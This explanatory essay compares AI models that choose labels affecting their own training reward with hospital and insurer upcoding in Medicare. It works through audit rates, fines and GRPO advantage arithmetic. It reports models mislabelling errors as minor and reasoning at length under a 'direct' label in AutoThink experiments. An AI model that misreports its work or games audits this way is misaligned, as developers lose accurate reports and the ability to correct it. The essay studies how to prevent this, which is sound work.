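# When AI systems classify their own cases to change how they are scored

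## How a self-chosen category changes a score

In self-classification, the party whose work is scored also chooses the category of the case, and the category determines which reward or penalty applies. This happens in AI training when a model rates how hard a question was or how bad its own mistake was. It happens on a far larger scale in health care, where hospitals and insurers are paid according to the diagnoses they report. Because the label is separate from the work, the scored party can sometimes raise its score by changing only the label.

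In an invented example, a company trains an AI agent to write software. After each task, the agent reports every error that tests found in its code and marks each one "minor" or "serious". A minor error lowers the score by 1 point and a serious one by 10. If one of the errors deletes customer records, the agent can falsely mark it "minor" and lose 1 point instead of 10, but the program will still delete the records.

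A designer could avoid this by deducting the same number of points for every error, say 5, but the agent would then have no reason to take more care over customer records than over the spelling on a menu. Cases also differ in difficulty. *Design and Development of the Diagnosis Related Group (DRGs)*, a document from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare (the US public insurance for older and disabled people), lists severity of illness, prognosis, treatment difficulty, need for intervention and use of resources as distinct ways patients vary. If hospitals were paid the same for every patient, one that took the hardest patients would lose money and have a reason to stop taking them.

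One reason to ask the scored party for the category is that it often knows the most about the case. The agent wrote the code and has the whole task in front of it, and the doctor has examined the patient. Anyone else would have to redo much of that work to assign the category. But the scored party often also gains from the category it chooses.

### What training does with a label

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and the system shifts towards whatever brought higher rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. Large language models first learn from huge amounts of text, and developers then use reinforcement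 learning to teach them particular skills, such as mathematics and programming.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of reward: a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, another AI model acting as judge, and a program, such as a unit test, that checks the answer. All three are stand-ins for what the developer wants. Wang and colleagues write the real objective for an answer y to a prompt x as r\*(x, y) and the training reward as r̃(x, y), and call the difference, r\* − r̃, the proxy gap. In their account, reward hacking happens when training pushes a model towards answers that score high on r̃ but do worse on r\*.

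In the coding example, the record-deleting bug deserves −10 but receives −1 after relabelling, so the gap is −10 − (−1) = −9, the negative of the points saved. Wang and colleagues also point out that a simplified reward gives the same score to answers that differ in what matters. Here, a minor error and a serious one labelled as minor both score −1.

How training strengthens a label depends on the update rule. A common one for language models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average of the group:

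Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result, Aᵢ, is called the "advantage". The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers to one programming task, and all four contain the record-deleting bug. The model labels the bug "serious" in three answers and "minor" in one. The rewards are −10, −10, −10 and −1, with a mean of −7.75 and a standard deviation of about 3.9. Each honest answer gets an advantage of about −0.58, and the mislabelled one gets about +1.73. Training therefore favours the mislabelled answer, even though its program has the same bug as the others.

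*FIPO* (2026), a paper on a related training method, observes that GRPO gives the same credit to every token of an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), whatever that token contributed. Training therefore reinforces the word "minor" along with everything else in the answer, including the faulty code. *RePO* (2025), a paper on another variant, notes that when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If the model never happens to write "minor" for a serious error, training has no such habit to reinforce. But once every answer carries the false label, they all score −1, and comparing them no longer makes the label more or less likely. Only an answer with no error, which would score 0, would still stand out.

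A model can learn to mislabel cases without intending to. It might first label a case "minor" falsely through carelessness or misjudgement, and the update strengthens that behavior because it scored well. A model might also mislabel deliberately, since current models can reason about how developers evaluate them, but developers can't tell from the rewards alone whether the mislabeling is deliberate or an unintended habit.

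### How Medicare prices a diagnosis

Medicare's two branches each contain a version of self-classification. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a monthly sum for each member, and the insurer covers the member's care. Medicare Advantage enrolled 55 percent of eligible people in 2025, and payments to its insurers are projected to be $615 billion in 2026, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly status report from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

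Traditional Medicare pays for most hospital stays by diagnosis-related group, or DRG, a category of stay with a fixed price. It used to reimburse hospitals for what they spent, but switched in 1984 to give them a reason to contain costs, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011). Each DRG has a weight that reflects the average resources its patients use. According to CMS's *Acute Inpatient PPS*, the price is a base rate multiplied by that weight. For fiscal year 2026, MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025) lists base rates of $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, together $7,277. Before adjustments for local wages and other factors, a stay in a group with a weight of 1 brings the hospital $7,277, and one in a group with a weight of 1.5 brings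 about $10,916.

The main diagnosis and the treatment, surgical or medical, determine the broad group. Most of the 346 broad groups split further by whether the patient has a complication or a major complication, which makes 772 groups in all. A hospital can list up to 24 secondary diagnoses, and the most serious one generally sets the severity level for the whole stay.

A single diagnosis can change how much Medicare pays a hospital for a pneumonia stay. The hospital determines the diagnoses and procedures, and rules then assign the stay to a payment group. *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021), a brief from the US health department's Office of Inspector General, puts the payment at $4,175 without complications, $5,691 with a minor one and $8,505 with a major one. In one stay it describes, the hospital submitted 24 secondary diagnoses,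 and only one counted as a major complication. Without that diagnosis, the hospital would have received about $2,800 less. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026), the rulebook for fiscal year 2027, has the same three-way split for pneumonia.

Medicare Advantage pays insurers more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs, a practice called risk adjustment. According to MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024), Medicare multiplies a monthly base rate, which depends partly on the insurer's bid, by the member's risk score. The score is based on age, sex, recorded diagnoses and a few other facts, such as disability.

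MedPAC gives an example using 2022 payment amounts. For an 80-year-old man, age and sex account for $6,726 a year. Diabetes without complications adds $1,284, so the insurer receives $8,010, or about $668 a month. If the insurer also reports vascular disease, it receives another $3,620, for a total of $11,630, or about $969 a month. The extra diagnosis raises the risk score and the payment by 45 percent, even if the man's health has not changed.

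More people handle the label here than in a hospital. Doctors record the diagnoses and the insurer submits them to Medicare, but insurers can influence what doctors record. NBER's *Upcoding* (2015), a summary of research by the economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton, describes electronic forms pre-filled with last year's diagnoses, and annual check-ups for members with high risk scores, which keep their diagnoses on record. Some insurers may also tie a doctor's pay to the patient's recorded diagnoses. Doctors in traditional Medicare have much less reason to record every condition because, as MedPAC notes, Medicare tends to pay them by procedure.

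Hospitals and insurers gain by reporting more severe cases, whereas the coding agent gains by reporting less severe errors. The incentive is the same in either direction, because changing the label changes the score without changing the case or error it describes.

### Four ways a score can rise

A score can rise after the labels change without anyone having lied. The simplest possibility, though, is that the label is false. For example, the agent might mark the record-deleting bug "minor", or a hospital might record acute respiratory failure in a patient who breathed normally throughout. In medicine this is called upcoding, which the HHS Office of Inspector General defines as billing for codes that do not fit the patient's condition.

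An agent's score can also rise because its labels have become more accurate or more complete. An agent that used to mark every doubtful error "serious" out of caution might learn to look more closely and mark the harmless ones "minor". Something similar happens when an insurer records a real condition that a doctor in traditional Medicare would have left out. MedPAC calls the tendency to record more diagnoses for the same people "coding intensity", whether it comes from thoroughness, fraud or something else, and concedes that the available data often cannot separate the causes. Research summarised by NBER found that patients with borderline signs of diabetes were more likely to receive the diagnosis in Medicare Advantage, and two honest doctors could disagree about whether such a diagnosis is false or just more complete.

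An agent can also change the case so that the label becomes true. If the scoring rules define a serious error as one that crashes the program, the agent can add a line that catches the crash and carries on with wrong data. The error now counts as minor, but the customer may be worse off than before. Similarly, the household robot that Dharna and colleagues describe can hide things in the wrong cabinets if its reward depends on minimising visible clutter. Sometimes changing the case does what the designer wanted. An agent that adds a backup, so that customers can recover every deleted record, has actually made a serious error less serious. In hospitals, a decision to operate can move a stay into a different DRG even when every code is accurate. Checking the codes against the record of the stay won't show whether the operation was medically necessary.

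Finally, the scored party can end up with easier cases. An agent that may decline tasks can take only those where serious errors are unlikely. NBER points out that hospitals may encourage some kinds of admission and discourage others when certain diagnoses pay well relative to what they cost to treat. In Medicare Advantage, "favourable selection" means that people who cost less than their risk scores predict enrol more often than people who cost more. This can happen without insurers selecting anyone. The possible causes MedPAC lists include people's own habits in seeking care and the design of the plans.

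These possibilities need different measurements. According to NBER, the economist Leemore Dafny studied how hospitals react to a change in DRG prices by looking separately at the codes, the number of admissions and the amount of care. A study of only the average price per stay would have combined all three.

### Three countermeasures, and how far hospitals resemble models

Audit sampling means checking a fraction of the reported labels against evidence and penalising those that fail. Under external classification, someone other than the scored party chooses the category, or the choice is based on data the party does not control. A category-independent penalty is the same whatever category the party reports, so the party gains nothing by relabelling.

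For the coding agent, these might be a reviewer who reopens one in twenty "minor" errors, a separate program that grades severity from the test logs, and a flat penalty per error. None of them solves the whole problem. A reviewer who compares labels with the written rules will pass an error that the agent altered to fit the rules, and a flat penalty brings back the problem of the misspelt menu. Whether a false label still improves the agent's score under an audit depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty for it.

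Most of the evidence on how these measures perform comes from medicine, because hospitals and insurers have dealt with self-classification for decades. The comparison with AI training could fail, however. A hospital has lawyers who can explain what a false claim might cost, and staff who may refuse to write one. It may also have to retrain people or buy software to change its coding, so a small difference in price may not justify the expense. A model in training can relabel an error with one word, without any such expense, and its scores change it directly at every update.

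However, a hospital can read the price list and work out which code would be profitable before anyone has used it, whereas a training method like GRPO can only reinforce labels that the model has produced. It is therefore not obvious in which direction the medical evidence misleads. A reasonable guess is that models respond to smaller differences in score than hospitals do to differences in price, and that deterrence carries over poorly to training. The threat of prosecution can restrain a hospital that is never audited, but a penalty in training affects the model only through the answers that were checked, unless the model already anticipates the check.

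## When a false category pays

When the coding agent marks a serious error "minor", it loses 1 point instead of 10 and so gains 9. Suppose a reviewer catches some of these false labels, takes back the 9 points and adds a fine. Write g for the gain, F for the fine and c for the chance that the reviewer catches a given false label. Compared with an honest label, a false one leaves the agent g points better off with probability 1 − c and F points worse off with probability c. On average it pays whenever

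(1 − c)g − cF > 0, which rearranges to g > c(g + F).

To remove the advantage, the designer needs a fine of at least g(1 − c)/c. If the reviewer catches one false label in ten, that is 9 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 81 points, for an error that costs 10 when the agent reports it honestly. The necessary fine grows quickly as the reviewer catches fewer:

| Share of false labels the reviewer catches | Smallest fine that cancels a gain of 9 |
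|---|---|
| 50% | 9 |
| 20% | 36 |
| 10% | 81 |
| 5% | 171 |
| 1% | 891 |

The chance of being caught, c, is the audit rate times the detection rate. A reviewer who reopens one in five errors labelled "minor" and recognises half of the false labels among them catches one in ten false labels.

With clawback alone, F is zero and the condition becomes g > cg, which holds for any c below 1. Taking back the gain therefore deters false labels only if the reviewer catches every one. If the reviewer catches one in ten, the agent keeps 90 percent of the gain from its false labels.

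*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same condition for AI agents that submit proposals for approval, but also accounts for the work of producing the report. If a convincing false report takes more work than an honest one, the extra work slightly discourages false reports even when nobody checks. (The paper's final inequality gives this term the wrong sign, but the result stated here follows from its expected payoffs.) For the coding agent, the extra work is close to zero, since "minor" is as easy to write as "serious".

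### Large fines, and which labels to check

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For someone indifferent to risk, only the expected punishment matters, which is the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. Catching people is expensive, so the cheapest policy would be to catch hardly anyone and punish those few very severely. But Becker cites estimates for seven US felonies in which offenders usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which doesn't fit indifference to risk.

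Some real penalties are large, but far from unlimited. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. The coding agent's fine of 81 points and the 9 points it returns add up to ten times its gain, the top of that range. The paper also cites Virginia, where toll evaders pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. A flat fee deters small cheats better than big ones. With the full $100 fee, catching one evader in 21 is enough to deter evasion of a $5 toll, but a $50 toll would require catching one in three.

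The same applies to hospital codes. At the pneumonia prices given earlier, falsely adding a major complication to a simple stay brings in $4,330, and a minor one $1,516. If the payer took the money back and charged a hypothetical $10,000 fine, it would have to catch about 30 percent of the false major complications to remove the expected gain, but only about 13 percent of the false minor ones.

Das and colleagues let the auditor set a separate audit rate for each reported category. In their model, the expected payoff of a false claim depends on the category claimed and is the same for everyone who claims it falsely. People tell the truth if their honest payment exceeds the expected payoff of the most profitable lie, and everyone below that level tells that lie. Extra checks on any other category change nothing, so the auditor should focus on the category that is currently most profitable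 to claim falsely. They also prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the auditor.

Some labels need no checking. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studies two parties who share the risk of an uncertain income that only one of them can see, where an audit reveals the truth at a cost. The informed party's payment must be the same for every outcome that isn't audited, because otherwise it would report whichever of those outcomes let it pay least. Audits are necessary only when it asks to pay less than this amount. A bond works this way because the firm owes a fixed sum and the lenders inspect its books only if it declares bankruptcy. Townsend also shows that auditing such requests at random can be better than auditing all of them, since the threat of an audit still deters lying and fewer audits cost less.

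For the coding agent, a reviewer can therefore leave "serious" labels alone and sample the "minor" ones. Serious errors matter more, but sampling the "serious" labels instead would reward the agent for not reporting errors as serious. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses audits of models that report how much each factor influenced a decision. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, a model that reports no important factors avoids the audits entirely. The paper proposes a minimum audit rate that doesn't depend on the report. Rewarding the model for each factor it reports would also stop it from leaving factors out, but it could then gain by listing factors that had no influence.

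An auditor also has to keep auditing as planned. Once audits have made everyone honest, the next one will find nothing and still cost money, so a purchaser who decides case by case will be tempted to stop. Kuhn and Siciliani (2008), in *Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care*, compare a health-care purchaser that can commit to an audit policy with one that can't. The result depends on how real quality and manipulation combine into the activity a hospital reports. If the two are added together and the purchaser sets the price, a purchaser that can't commit pays a higher price but audits just as much and gets the same net benefit. If they are multiplied, the purchaser without commitment pays a higher price, audits more and ends up worse off. Developers should find commitment easier, because they can write the audit rate into the training code.

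### Why rare audits work badly in training

Rewards in language-model training usually lie in a narrow range. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A designer could scale down the coding agent's penalties to fit this range, so that a false label the reviewer catches scores −1. An honestly reported serious error would then carry a penalty of about 0.11 and a minor one about 0.01, and both penalties could be negligible compared with the reward for a working program.

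If the designer caps the fine instead, the penalties for different categories have to move closer together. With a fine of at most 9 and a reviewer who catches one false label in ten, lying gains nothing on average only if the gap is at most 0.1 × 9 / 0.9 = 1 point, compared with the original 9.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out this trade-off for students who report their own exam scores. Every student gets at least a grade γ without any check, and the lowest grade the examiner may give is −ξ. A student who reports a grade t above γ must then face a check with probability of at least

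(t − γ) / (t + ξ).

This is the audit condition again, with a gain of t − γ and a penalty of γ + ξ. If the lowest possible grade is zero and some students deserve zero, the examiner must check everyone to grade everyone correctly. Raising γ reduces the number of checks needed but gives the weakest students higher grades than they deserve. With grades distributed like SAT scores, Meir and colleagues find that checking 20 percent of students keeps the average excess below 5 percent of the grade.

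Rare audits also provide little training signal. Suppose the developer audits 1 percent of answers and the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. The chance that a group of 16 contains any audited answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent. In the other 85 percent of groups, a false "minor" scores 9 points higher than an honest "serious", so training reinforces the false label.

One statistical remedy is to divide each correction by the probability of the audit. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), which studies how to allocate a limited audit budget during GRPO training, shows that on average this has the same effect on rewards as auditing everything. At an audit rate of one in ten, a correction of 9 points becomes 90, which cancels the 9-point gain and adds the 81-point fine.

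Even with the right average, an audit can come too late. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculate how strongly a group of n answers pushes a model towards an honest verdict, using a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The expected push is

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (difference in expected reward),

where h is the probability that the model gives the honest verdict. With 16 answers, the factor in front of the reward difference is 3.75 when h is one half, but only about 0.15 when h is 1 percent. Once nearly every answer carries the false label, a group rarely contains an honest one for training to reinforce. If every answer in a group is a hack, even auditing them all doesn't help, as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* shows.

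Standard GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov note moves the threshold at which honesty scores better. Rare, heavy penalties can move it a long way. Take 16 answers that all contain the record-deleting bug, 8 with an honest label and 8 with a false one. If the reviewer catches no false labels, each has an advantage of +1, for a total of +8. If the reviewer catches one and penalizes it 81 points, that low score also inflates the standard deviation, so the eight false labels total only about −0.4. A reviewer who catches one false label in ten will catch none of the eight in 43 percent of such groups. Averaged over all the groups, the false labels have a total advantage of nearly 3, although the penalty should have made lying and honesty equally good.

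A larger penalty doesn't solve this. In a group of 16, no answer's advantage can fall below about −3.9, however low its reward, so even an unlimited penalty would leave the false labels ahead by about 2. But if the reviewer catches half of them and applies a penalty of 9, the distortion disappears and the two labels do equally well.

This suggests that Becker's policy of tiny probabilities and huge punishments is a poor guide to training, and one experiment supports this. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports training runs with the same expected fine but different audit rates: 2 percent with a fine of 50, 5 percent with a fine of 20, and 20 percent with a fine of 5. The rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the audit rate. The gain is modest, but there would be none if the model responded like a risk-neutral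 offender. Targeting audits at answers on which two measures of quality disagreed worked about as well per audit as choosing answers at random. It also gave the model a threshold to stay under, and slightly more answers than expected fell just below it.

An audit doesn't have to cover everything. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the automatic checker checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could score by copying it. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers was enough to reduce the copying and raise the share of correct answers. But a quarter is far more than 1 percent, and correct demonstrations made up 30 percent of the model's initial examples, so training had plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

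### When the audit is wrong

A reviewer will sometimes mistake an honest label for a false one. Suppose the reviewer audits one in ten "minor" labels, catches every false one among them and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the honest ones it audits. Each wrongful rejection deducts 90 points from the agent's score. This adds 0.1 × 0.05 × 90 = 0.45 points to the average penalty for an honestly labeled minor error, raising it from 1 point to 1.45.

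Wrongful penalties can also weaken deterrence. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it makes innocence less of a protection against punishment. If the coding agent's reviewer samples all labels and wrongly fines 5 percent of the honest "serious" labels it checks, the smallest effective fine rises from 81 to about 85. At an error rate of 50 percent, it rises to 162.

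Very large fines make these mistakes dangerous. Suppose the reviewer checks one in ten "minor" labels, as before, but the fine is 400 points and 30 percent of honest labels fail the check. An honest "minor" label then loses the agent more than 13 points on average. The agent would do better to mark every minor error "serious" and lose 10 points for each, so the audit itself would produce false labels.

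### Leaving the category to someone else

Under external classification, the agent can't gain by writing a different label, but the classifier's mistakes still matter. Suppose a separate program labels 20 percent of serious errors minor and 10 percent of minor errors serious. The agent then loses 8.2 points on average for a serious error and 1.9 for a minor one. The gap is 6.3 points instead of 9, so the agent has about 30 percent less reason to take special care over serious errors. In general, the gap shrinks by a percentage equal to the sum of the two error rates, and it disappears when they add up to 100 percent.

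That calculation assumes the mistakes are random. If the program always misses the same kind of serious error, training can push the agent towards making that kind of error, much as the model in the digit experiment learned to get only the last two digits right. The average error rate measured before training would then understate the problem.

Classification isn't really external if the classifier relies on records that the agent wrote. *Upcoding and heterogeneity in hospitals' response* (Milcent, 2016) describes a French payment system in which each hospital sends its recorded diagnoses and procedures to a national statistics agency, whose program assigns every stay to a DRG. Although the hospital doesn't assign the DRG, it chooses most of the information the program uses. Similarly, if a severity grader relies on the coding agent's summary, and the summary describes the deletion of the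 customer records as "removed unused rows", the grader will probably call the error minor. Test logs from a machine that the agent can't write to would be much harder to fake.

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. In the version by Hardt and others that Meir and colleagues describe, a designer publishes a classifier and a contestant can alter its inputs at a cost, for instance to get a loan. The contestant gains from a false input when the better classification is worth more than the cost of the alteration. Many real systems combine self-reported data with data the scorer already has. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, consider social services agencies that score people on both and can audit some of the reports. External classification thus often reduces the need for audits without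 removing it, and the audit condition still applies to whatever the scored party writes.

### One penalty for every error

A category-independent penalty is the same for every error. If a fifth of the coding agent's errors are serious and it labels all its errors honestly, the average penalty under category-based scoring is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 points per error. A uniform penalty of 2.8 deducts the same total, but it is 7.2 points too low for each serious error and 1.8 points too high for each minor one.

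This changes which errors the agent has reason to prevent. Suppose an extra test prevents one serious error, but the agent loses 4 points for the time it takes. The test is worth running if the error would lose the agent 10 points, but not if it would lose only 2.8. Stigler calls the missing incentive "marginal deterrence". If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has committed an assault faces no extra punishment for killing.

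The average may then also become wrong. If the agent becomes careless and 40 percent of its errors are serious, the matching uniform penalty is 4.6. Raising the penalty to 4.6 restores the total but still gives the agent no particular reason to avoid serious errors.

A designer can also bring the two penalties closer together without making them equal. Penalties of 2 points for a minor error and 6 for a serious one keep the average at 2.8 and cut the gain from a false label to 4. If a reviewer catches one false label in ten, the necessary fine falls from 81 points to 36. Under the 9-point cap discussed above, the penalties would have to be as close as 2.6 and 3.6. The more false labels a designer can catch, and the larger the fine it can impose, the more closely the penalties can reflect the actual harm.

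Health economists have reached similar results for hospital prices. According to Naegelen and Mougeot, no payment scheme without audits can both give severe cases more intensive treatment and deter hospitals from upcoding, or recording mild cases as severe. With audits, a payer can split a category by severity if enough patients are mild cases.

Payers have split DRGs into finer groups because hospitals were turning away the expensive patients in each group, which economists call cherry-picking. Savva, Debo and Shumsky show in *Hospital Reimbursement in the Presence of Cherry Picking and Upcoding* that upcoding can undo the benefit. In their model, a hospital is paid the average cost of treating patients in the same group at other hospitals. Suppose those other hospitals treat 100 complex patients at $8,000 each and 25 simple patients at $4,000 each, but falsely code the simple ones as complex.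 The payment for a complex patient falls to $7,200, so a hospital loses $800 on each patient who really is complex and has a new reason to turn those patients away. Savva and colleagues find that under some conditions finer groups leave society worse off than coarse ones.

They propose that, for each DRG, the payer compare the number of patients a hospital treats with the number expected from other hospitals' statistics, and add or subtract money in proportion to the difference. A hospital that recodes simple patients as complex would then report fewer simple patients than expected and lose money for the shortfall. In their model, the right rates eliminate upcoding without anyone opening a patient's file.

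A developer could try something similar by comparing the share of errors that an agent marks "serious" with the share in earlier tests. But training is supposed to change that share, and it could fall either because the agent had learned to avoid serious errors or because it had learned to hide them. The developer would have to inspect some of the errors to tell which had happened.

### Making the honest choice the best one

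Lying is tempting in the coding example because "minor" scores better than "serious" whatever the error was. A designer can sometimes set the scores so that the best choice depends on what the error actually was. Insurers do something similar when they offer a cheap policy that leaves the first $2,000 of any damage to the customer and an expensive one that covers everything. Customers who expect few accidents tend to take the cheap policy, so the insurer learns something about their risk from their choice, without any inspection. Economists call such a set of options a menu of contracts.

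Abstention rewards are a simple menu for a language model, and developers already train models with them. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. If it has a probability p of being right, answering brings p − (1 − p)λ on average. That is more than 0 only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, which gives the scores of +1, 0 and −1 that Pan and colleagues analyse, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75 percent with λ = 3 and to 90 percent with λ = 9. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, start from the threshold, τ, and award 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for an error and 0 for abstaining. This is the same rule on a different scale, with λ = τ/(1 − τ).

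"I don't know" is a category the model chooses for itself, but nobody has to audit it, because a model that abstains on a question it could probably answer only loses points. The scheme also fits Townsend's result, since abstaining goes unchecked and always earns the same score, while the developer checks every answer that could earn more.

But the reward for the unchecked choice must not be too high. Bottman and Oblomkov study a model that reviews programs. It can call a program correct, which earns a reward of b without any check, or call it buggy and supply an input meant to make it fail, which earns r if the input works. If the program has a bug and the model would find a working input with probability p, reporting the bug earns more on average only when p × r > b. At r = 1 and b = 0.8, a model that succeeds 70 percent of the time earns more by calling the buggy program correct.

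Proper scoring rules offer a range of choices instead of two. Under these formulas, people maximise their expected score by reporting their true estimate. One example is 2sx − x², where x is the reported probability of being right, and s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reporting 0.9 gains 0.99 points if the answer is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone with an even chance of being right would average 0.09 points by reporting 0.9, but 0.25 by honestly reporting 0.5.

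Meir and colleagues use such a rule for exams in which a good student may have a bad day, so a low test score doesn't prove that the student lied. Grades run from 0 to 1. A student who reports x faces a test with probability x. Without the test, the grade is x + 1/4, and with it, the grade is 2s − 3/4, where s is now the test result. For a student whose true average is t, the expected grade is 1/4 + 2tx − x², which is highest when the student reports x = t. The examiner never has to decide who cheated. However, the expected grade can be as much as a quarter of the scale too high, and if competence is spread evenly, half the students have to sit the test.

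These rules reward honest estimates, but they don't make the estimates accurate. Terven and colleagues note that a model's estimate of its own chance of being right may be wrong. With λ = 3, a model that estimates this chance at 90 percent will answer. If it is actually right 60 percent of the time, it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer, even though it reported its estimate honestly.

The rules also need an outcome to score against. The developer could ask the coding agent for the probability that an error destroys data, then run the program on a copy of the database. If the damage would appear only months after training ends, the developer has nothing to compare the estimate with.

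## Training experiments in which a model declares how much it will reason

Language models do better on hard questions when they write out their reasoning before they answer, but the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. On an easy question, most of that text adds computation and delay without improving the answer. In 2025, several research groups therefore trained models to decide whether to reason at length or answer directly on each question.

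The models in these experiments normally write their reasoning in a marked block and give the answer after closing it. If a model closes the block with its first token, the training program records the answer as direct. One group used a special marker for short answers instead. A correct direct answer earns more than a correct reasoned one, so the model's choice of first token is a label that affects its own score. In the simplest version of the scheme, the program checks only the final answer, not how much reasoning comes before it.

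### Reasoning at length under a "direct" label

*Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoThink, a method that rewards answers according to their label and whether they are correct. An answer labelled as reasoning earns 1 point if correct and 0 if wrong. An answer labelled as direct earns 2 points if correct and loses 1 if wrong.

Suppose a model is right with probability q when it reasons and p when it doesn't. Reasoning brings q points on average, and a direct answer brings 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. The direct answer is the better choice when

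p > (1 + q) / 3.

If a model is right 80 percent of the time with reasoning, it should answer directly only when it would be right more than 60 percent of the time without reasoning. An honest model would therefore reason only on questions where reasoning helps.

But the model can also reason under the direct label. Its chance of being right is then q under either label, and the direct label earns an average of 3q − 1 points instead of q. This is higher whenever q is above one half, so on any question the model usually gets right by reasoning, it scores highest by reasoning and calling the answer direct.

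In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often AutoThink's labels were misleading. They tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME24, a set of thirty problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. After the first of AutoThink's three training stages, the answers that the model labelled direct averaged 10,845 tokens, only 9 percent fewer than the 11,976 for those it labelled as reasoning. In one AutoThink answer they reproduce, the model closed the reasoning block immediately, continued with "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then closed the block a second time before giving the correct answer.

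AutoThink's first stage may have encouraged this. Tu and colleagues found that with the simple reward alone, the model soon reasoned about everything, so in the first stage they cut the reward for whichever label appears on more than half of a batch of answers. If 80 percent carry the reasoning label, a correct reasoned answer earns 0.4 points instead of 1, while a correct direct one still earns 2. Falsely labelling a correct reasoned answer as direct then gains the model 1.6 points instead of 1. The cut depends only on how often the model uses each label, so the model can avoid it by relabelling answers without changing them.

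The second stage drops this adjustment, and the third gives a higher reward to shorter correct answers. Direct answers to AIME24 problems then averaged 4,537 tokens, shorter than before but still long.

One of Tu and colleagues' tests suggests that much of the reasoning had moved from the reasoning block into the answer. They forced the fully trained model to skip the block on every question in five sets of mathematics problems. Its responses still averaged 4,722 tokens, compared with 5,108 when it could choose whether to use the block, and its accuracy fell only from 51.7 to 50.9 percent. When they did the same to the model as it was before training, its responses averaged 2,528 tokens and its accuracy fell from 48.6 to 37.5 percent. Tu and colleagues list this kind of reward hacking among AutoThink's limitations.

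### What kept direct answers short

A smaller bonus reduces what a model gains from a false label. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer under either label and adds 0.05 for the direct label, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the model is right 90 percent of the time with reasoning, a direct answer scores better on average only if the model is right more than 85 percent of the time without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also make half of the training answers start as direct ones, because the original model almost never skips its reasoning.

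Small increases in the bonus greatly changed how often the model labelled its AIME24 answers direct. It did so for 0.2 percent of answers with no bonus, 40 percent with a bonus of 0.05, and 84 percent with a bonus of 0.1. Accuracy fell from 34.8 percent to 31.0 and then 26.7 percent. This fits the earlier guess that models respond to smaller differences in score than hospitals do to differences in price.

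According to Gan and colleagues, AdaptThink also gives every direct answer the same maximum length, although the reward that Zhang and colleagues define contains no such cap. Any uniform cap is hard to set because long-winded reasoning about a simple sum can take fewer tokens than a genuine direct solution to a competition problem. A cap low enough to catch the needless reasoning would also penalise the direct solution.

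In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) try to prevent false labels before the model receives any rewards. They first use supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For each question, it sees a reasoning marker followed by a long answer from a large reasoning model, and a short-answer marker followed by a short answer from a small model that doesn't reason at length. When reinforcement learning starts, the model already tends to write briefly after the short-answer marker, so there is little hidden reasoning to reinforce.

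A correct short answer earns 1 point, a correct reasoned one somewhat less, and a wrong answer loses 1 point under either label. Ordinary GRPO worked badly with these rewards. It averages the update over all the tokens in an answer, so the marker at the start of a long answer counted much less than one at the start of a short answer. Within 120 updates, the model had almost stopped reasoning. Fang and colleagues solved this by updating the marker separately from the rest of the answer.

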